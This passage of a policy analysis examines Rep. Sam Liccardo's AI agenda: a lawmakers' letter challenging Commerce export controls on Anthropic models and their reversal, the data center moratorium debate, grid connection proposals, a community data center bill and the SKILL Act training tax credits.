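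On June 18, Liccardo, Obernolte, Ted Lieu (a California Democrat) and Scott Franklin (a Florida Republican) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), contains twelve questions. They asked for answers by June 26 and offered to hear any secret material in a classified meeting.

Several of the four lawmakers' questions concerned the law. They understood that Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company it needs a license and is much faster than writing a general rule. They also understood that Commerce had relied on its authority over emerging technologies, and noted that federal law requires consultation among agencies and public notice when it does so. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip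 it. They also asked for the factual basis for the claimed risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and the technical tests behind it.

Perhaps the most important question was whether other companies' models could do the same things. OpenAI also had a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and anyone can download an open-weight model. If those models were about as capable as Fable 5, restricting Fable 5 would help Anthropic's competitors a lot while hindering foreign spy agencies very little. The lawmakers asked whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers.

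They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before acting, who could restore access, and by what criteria. These are basic questions of fairness that would matter just as much if the restrictions were right, and the letter took no position on whether they were. That probably helped Liccardo win two Republican signatures three months after his amendment had failed on party lines. But Lutnick did not have to answer the letter.

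### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a select group of organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring Fable 5 the next day (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, but S&P Global later described the reversal as partial. Commerce kept the right to impose the requirement again.

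The first concession came on the lawmakers' deadline for a reply, which is only weak evidence that their letter had any effect. Anthropic was already negotiating with officials, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers had protested that the ban was hampering defensive work. Lutnick said he lifted the controls because of Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future ones.

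No written reply to the four lawmakers appears to be public, but Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, addressed some of the same questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said the restrictions had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because an "is informed" letter does not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application does. His explanation only partly answers the legal question of whether Commerce could control the models as an emerging technology without following the process the statute sets out for such controls.

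Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler also said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the office that Liccardo wants to judge AI safety. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no test results or comparison with rival models, so it remains unclear whether Commerce had held Anthropic to the same standard as other companies.

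Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, called this ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic's position was close to theirs. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Kessler pointed to Trump's June executive order, under which developers can voluntarily share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path. After what happened to Fable 5, developers might reasonably doubt that sharing their models is voluntary.

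Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed in May to start talks between their governments on AI, and by July officials expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the first round in September. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the two sides might at most agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model. After the leaders met in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported.

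On September 16, Liccardo, Lieu, Trahan and George Whitesides led a group of 107 House Democrats in demanding that Speaker Mike Johnson cancel an upcoming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to a release from Liccardo's office carried by Targeted News Service.

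## Data centers and job training

Liccardo has pushed Congress to act on AI safety, but he does not want the country to build AI more slowly. He made that case in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that his office republished on February 9. He was answering Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who had called for a moratorium on building data centers, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models. Liccardo agreed that Americans had reason to worry about jobs and electricity bills, but he thought Congress should use the building boom to fix both problems rather than stop it.

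### The argument over a moratorium

Liccardo wrote that "no amount of regulation will stop AI development" and that slowing innovation would "ensure that China writes the rules for the next century." These claims are consistent only if he means that American rules can slow American companies but not the technology worldwide. On that reading, a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead without making anyone safer.

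This is a serious argument against a long pause that China does not join, but "ensure" is too strong. The harm would depend on how long the pause lasted, how much computing power existing sites could supply, and whether American companies would build abroad instead. Liccardo did not estimate any of these. His argument is also weak against milder measures, such as making a data center pay for its own power lines.

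Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York later turned the idea into a bill that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. According to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers*, an article hostile to the bill, that law would have to include federal review of AI products before release, protection against job losses, local approval of projects, and a way to share the industry's wealth with the public. Sanders said the pause would provide time to work out how to make AI safe.

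The best argument for a moratorium is that it would make companies want Congress to finish writing rules for AI. Companies have little reason to accept new rules while they can build without them, and Liccardo himself says that Congress takes decades to regulate technology. Mistakes are also hard to reverse, because a utility's other customers may keep paying for power plants and lines even if demand for AI falls. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, adds that developers count on winning approval before towns can assess the risks, and that the promised economic benefits rarely arrive.

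The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counted 28 large data centers waiting to connect to the state's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts. Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium* argued that one in four New Yorkers already could not afford their energy bills. The legislature passed a one-year halt to new permits for sites that draw more than 20 megawatts at peak, and a moratorium was in effect by late July, as Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*.

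A one-year pause is much easier to defend than the Sanders bill, which has no end date and sets conditions that Congress is unlikely to meet soon. The Sanders bill would also block data centers in towns that want them. Liccardo discussed only the national pause in his article, so he has not really answered the case for a short pause while a state writes its rules.

### Faster grid connection for developers that pay

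Liccardo's plan for electricity bills would offer quicker grid approval to data center developers that agree to invest in batteries and grid improvements. He told The Almanac that a data center can wait three to five years for permission to connect to the grid. His article also proposed a single permitting process, with a fast track for companies that build microgrids (small power systems that can run separately from the main grid).

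Batteries can help because a utility has to plan for the hours when demand is highest. If a data center needs 100 megawatts but the local grid can spare only 80 between 5 and 9 p.m., the developer could wait years for a new line or install a battery that supplies the other 20 for those four hours (80 megawatt-hours in all) and recharges overnight. ESS News' *California’s SB 886 could make storage a prerequisite for data center interconnection* notes that developers can speed up connection by using batteries to prove to the utility that a site will stay within its limit.

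However, a battery does not generate power, so it would do little for a region that is short of electricity all day. Liccardo overstated the plan's benefits when he told The Almanac that it would "solve the intermittency problem of renewables." Faster permits would not fix every delay either. Liccardo himself listed late deliveries of gas turbines as a bottleneck, and moving one developer up the line for a turbine would delay another. He also promised relief "without spending taxpayer dollars", though he wanted to restore tax incentives for energy storage, which would cost the Treasury money.

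Liccardo does not appear to have introduced a bill for this plan. The closest match is the Power for the People Act, a House bill. According to Rep. John Garamendi's office, it would create a separate queue for data centers and give priority to those that bring their own power and batteries, reduce pollution and create good jobs.

Congress has meanwhile moved toward making developers pay whether or not they want faster approval. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill on the cost of grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). A Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). In November the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broader bill to speed up energy projects. It would direct federal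 regulators to make large data centers cover their electricity costs and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it on December 1, in a vote that divided Democrats, and sent it to President Trump (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026).

If that bill becomes law, Liccardo's offer will need revising, because a developer can't earn special treatment by paying for upgrades that every large data center must pay for. It would still be worth rewarding developers for batteries and for clean power beyond what the law requires.

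### The Data Center Community Empowerment Act

Liccardo's one data center bill, the Data Center Community Empowerment Act, is about local decisions. He introduced it on November 18, 2026, with Scott Peters, a California Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich of Alaska and Erin Houchin of Indiana. "Local communities should decide whether hyperscalers build in their backyards," he said in his office's announcement, *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026), referring to the companies that run the largest data centers. He argued that small towns get "steamrolled" because they lack the expertise to negotiate with these companies.

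Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced the Senate version on October 1, and it went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. The bill would have the Energy Department give state, local and tribal governments expert advice on a project's electricity demand, water use, economic effects and likely tax revenue, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*. The department would also publish a plain-language toolkit. It could not recommend approving or rejecting a particular project, and local officials would keep the final say. KSL's article mentions no budget, which matters because analyzing hundreds of individual projects would be expensive, unlike publishing a toolkit.

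The bill addresses the imbalance between developers, who negotiate these deals often, and towns, which may do so once. Brad Carson of ARI, who had attacked the preemption in the Great American AI Act draft, endorsed this bill because it would give officials the information to secure fair deals.

But good advice to officials may never reach residents. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found agreements that stop local governments from telling the public about data center deals in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had an existing, approved or proposed data center. Neither the announcement nor KSL's summary describes any limit on these agreements. Liccardo has also called the administration's approach to AI "all-gas", so towns might doubt that advice from its Energy Department is independent. The ban on recommendations helps, but an agency can still favor a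 project through the forecasts it chooses.

Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a much stronger bill two weeks later. It would require a federal permit, let nearby residents comment before a decision, and make approval depend partly on whether the developer covers the costs it creates, according to Edwards's *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (2026). Under Liccardo's bill, a town would learn about those costs, but the developer would not have to pay them.

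Liccardo introduced his bill two weeks after midterm elections in which, as Edwards noted, data centers had become an important issue in both candidate races and ballot measures. In Utah, Curtis's home state, a large project proposed in Box Elder County had already provoked a strong backlash. According to KSL, the backlash probably helped to unseat several local officials and the president of the state Senate in the 2026 primaries. Opposition was also widespread nationally. In a Gallup poll cited by The Almanac, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area.

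In his February article, Liccardo listed local permits among the delays that Congress should shorten, which is hard to reconcile with local control. He has not said whether his single permitting process would replace a town's approval, which would contradict what he said in November, or cover only grid connection and environmental review. The narrower process would be compatible with his November position, but a town could still refuse a project that had passed every federal step.

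More charitably, he may expect his terms to persuade towns to accept data centers. People object to data centers largely because of bills, water and noise, and a developer that brought its own batteries and paid for its own power lines would remove part of the objection about bills. But local choice has a limit, because a town may welcome a data center for its tax revenue while customers elsewhere on the same grid pay more for power. Advising the town would not protect those customers.

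### How the SKILL Act would pay employers

The February article also proposed tax credits for employers that train workers with colleges, an idea from the 2025 innovation agenda. Liccardo introduced them on June 24, 2026, as the Supporting Knowledge through Industry-Led Learning (SKILL) Act, joined by Jimmy Panetta, another California Democrat. An employer would receive $2,500 for each student who completed a program it supported, and another $2,500 for each graduate it hired full time. For an employer that supports a program with 40 graduates and hires 10 of them, the sum is:

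40 × $2,500 + 10 × $2,500 = $100,000 + $25,000 = $125,000

That figure is a maximum. *Supporting Knowledge through Industry-Led Learning Act* (2026), a March draft that his office posted, sets the credit at the lesser of that figure and the amount a state agency allocates to the employer. If the agency allocated $80,000, the employer would get that amount. States would award the credits competitively from a national pool of $500 million a year, divided among them by population, from 2027 through 2031.

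To qualify, an employer would need the state agency to certify that it contributes to the program. The employer could contribute by helping design courses, offering internships or apprenticeships, opening its laboratories, or donating cash, equipment or services. A public college would have to offer the program, and students would have to be able to finish it in two years or less. This is narrower than the proposal in the February article, which also called for employers to work with unions, high schools and nonprofits.

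The draft sets no minimum contribution. His office's one-page summary, *The SKILL Act*, argues that employers would have "skin in the game", but a company could qualify by advising on a curriculum, which might cost it very little. Several companies could also support the same program, and the state's allocation would be the only check on each of them counting the same 40 graduates.

The formula also rewards hiring less than Liccardo suggests. He told The Almanac that hiring a program's graduates is the only real proof of an employer's commitment to it, but the employer in the example above would earn $100,000 of its $125,000 even if it hired nobody. The draft doesn't specify how long a new hire has to stay.

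The bill, H.R. 9438, went to the House Ways and Means Committee on the day he introduced it, and wtfvote.us' *SKILL Act* (2026) showed no further action as of July. Like the data center bill, it will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed a different credit in February. Their bill, the *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), would help companies teach AI skills to their current employees.

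| | SKILL Act | AI Workforce Training Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | Students in public college programs | The company's current employees |
| Credit | $2,500 per graduate, plus $2,500 per graduate hired | 30% of training costs, up to $2,500 per employee each year |
| Minimum spending | None | None, but the credit rises only with spending |
| National limit | $500 million a year through 2031 | None |

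Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, a company that spent $2,000 on each of 40 employees would get back $24,000 of its $80,000. It would need to spend about $8,333 on an employee to reach the $2,500 limit. Wages paid during a course count as training costs, so a large part of the credit could go toward salaries the company was already paying. But the company would always bear most of the cost, so it would have more reason to avoid useless courses than under the SKILL Act. The SKILL Act would do more for people who don't yet have a job in the field.

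### Paying for training that would happen anyway

A credit of either kind is wasted if the employer would have done the same thing without it, which economists call deadweight. Liccardo's office cites no study of earlier hiring or training credits in its announcement, *Rep. Liccardo Introduces SKILL Act to Prepare Workers* (2026), or in its summary. His evidence consists of examples, most of which suggest that deadweight would be a problem.

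Liccardo often mentions a partnership from his time as mayor, when Alaska Airlines helped pay to expand a California State University mechanics program because the airline could not find enough mechanics in San Jose. The example shows that such partnerships can work, but also that a company with a serious shortage of workers may pay for one without the SKILL Act. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and sent an executive to the bill's launch at West Valley College, already works with colleges. Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft also do so under agreements with California, according to the Los Gatan.

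Gabriel Huerta, a Mission College graduate who spoke at the launch, is an even less suitable example. San José Spotlight reported that he became a technician at the Santa Clara Valley Water District, which paid for his remaining classes and let him do lab work on its equipment. The district did this without the credit, and it would gain nothing from the credit if the bill passed, because it is a public agency that pays no federal income tax.

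The competition for credits could reduce the waste, since a state agency could favor new programs or smaller employers that have never worked with a college. The draft does not direct agencies to do so. Congress could also pay only for graduates beyond the number a program previously produced, or move most of the money to the hiring payment and require the worker to stay for a year.

### What displaced workers would need

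Liccardo argues for relying on employers because they will know which skills they need before the government does. At the launch he said federal spending on retraining is well-intended but not always effective, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Liccardo to introduce bill incentivizing employers to invest in job training*. He is probably right about skills that are scarce now. The February article mentioned a shortage of 5,000 mechanics at Ford and a persistent lack of electricians, and a short course that leads to one of those jobs is a good use of public money. The dean of science and math at West Valley College told San José Spotlight that a student could earn a certificate in 15 to 16 weeks and start at $91,000, though he did not say how many do.

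The bill looks very small compared with the danger his office cites to justify it. According to the bill's summary, AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. In a US labor force of roughly 170 million, 20% unemployment would mean about 34 million people out of work. At the example's ratio of hires to graduates, $500 million would cover 160,000 graduates a year.

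The bill's credit would go to the employer, so it would not directly help a laid-off accountant with a mortgage pay for food and housing during a course. The bill also does not reserve places for people who have lost jobs, so employers may prefer to support programs full of younger students who are cheaper to hire. If AI reduces the total number of jobs rather than moving them to new fields, better training would mostly change who gets the remaining jobs.

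Another bipartisan bill, from Glenn Thompson of Pennsylvania and Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon, would direct help to workers instead. It would create tax-free education savings accounts that employers, family and others could contribute to, and that could pay for longer university courses as well as short ones, according to the Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici (2026). Workers could choose training that no local employer supports. But the accounts would help only if they had money in them, and people who have just lost a job can rarely save. Liccardo calls the SKILL Act "one tool" of the many that workers will need, and he has not yet proposed one that would replace lost wages during retraining.
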